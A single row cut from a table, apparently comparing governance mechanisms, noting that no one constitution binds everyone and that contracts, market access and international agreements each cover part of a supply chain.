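| One constitution that binds everyone | No | Contracts, market access and agreements between countries can each cover part of the supply chain |
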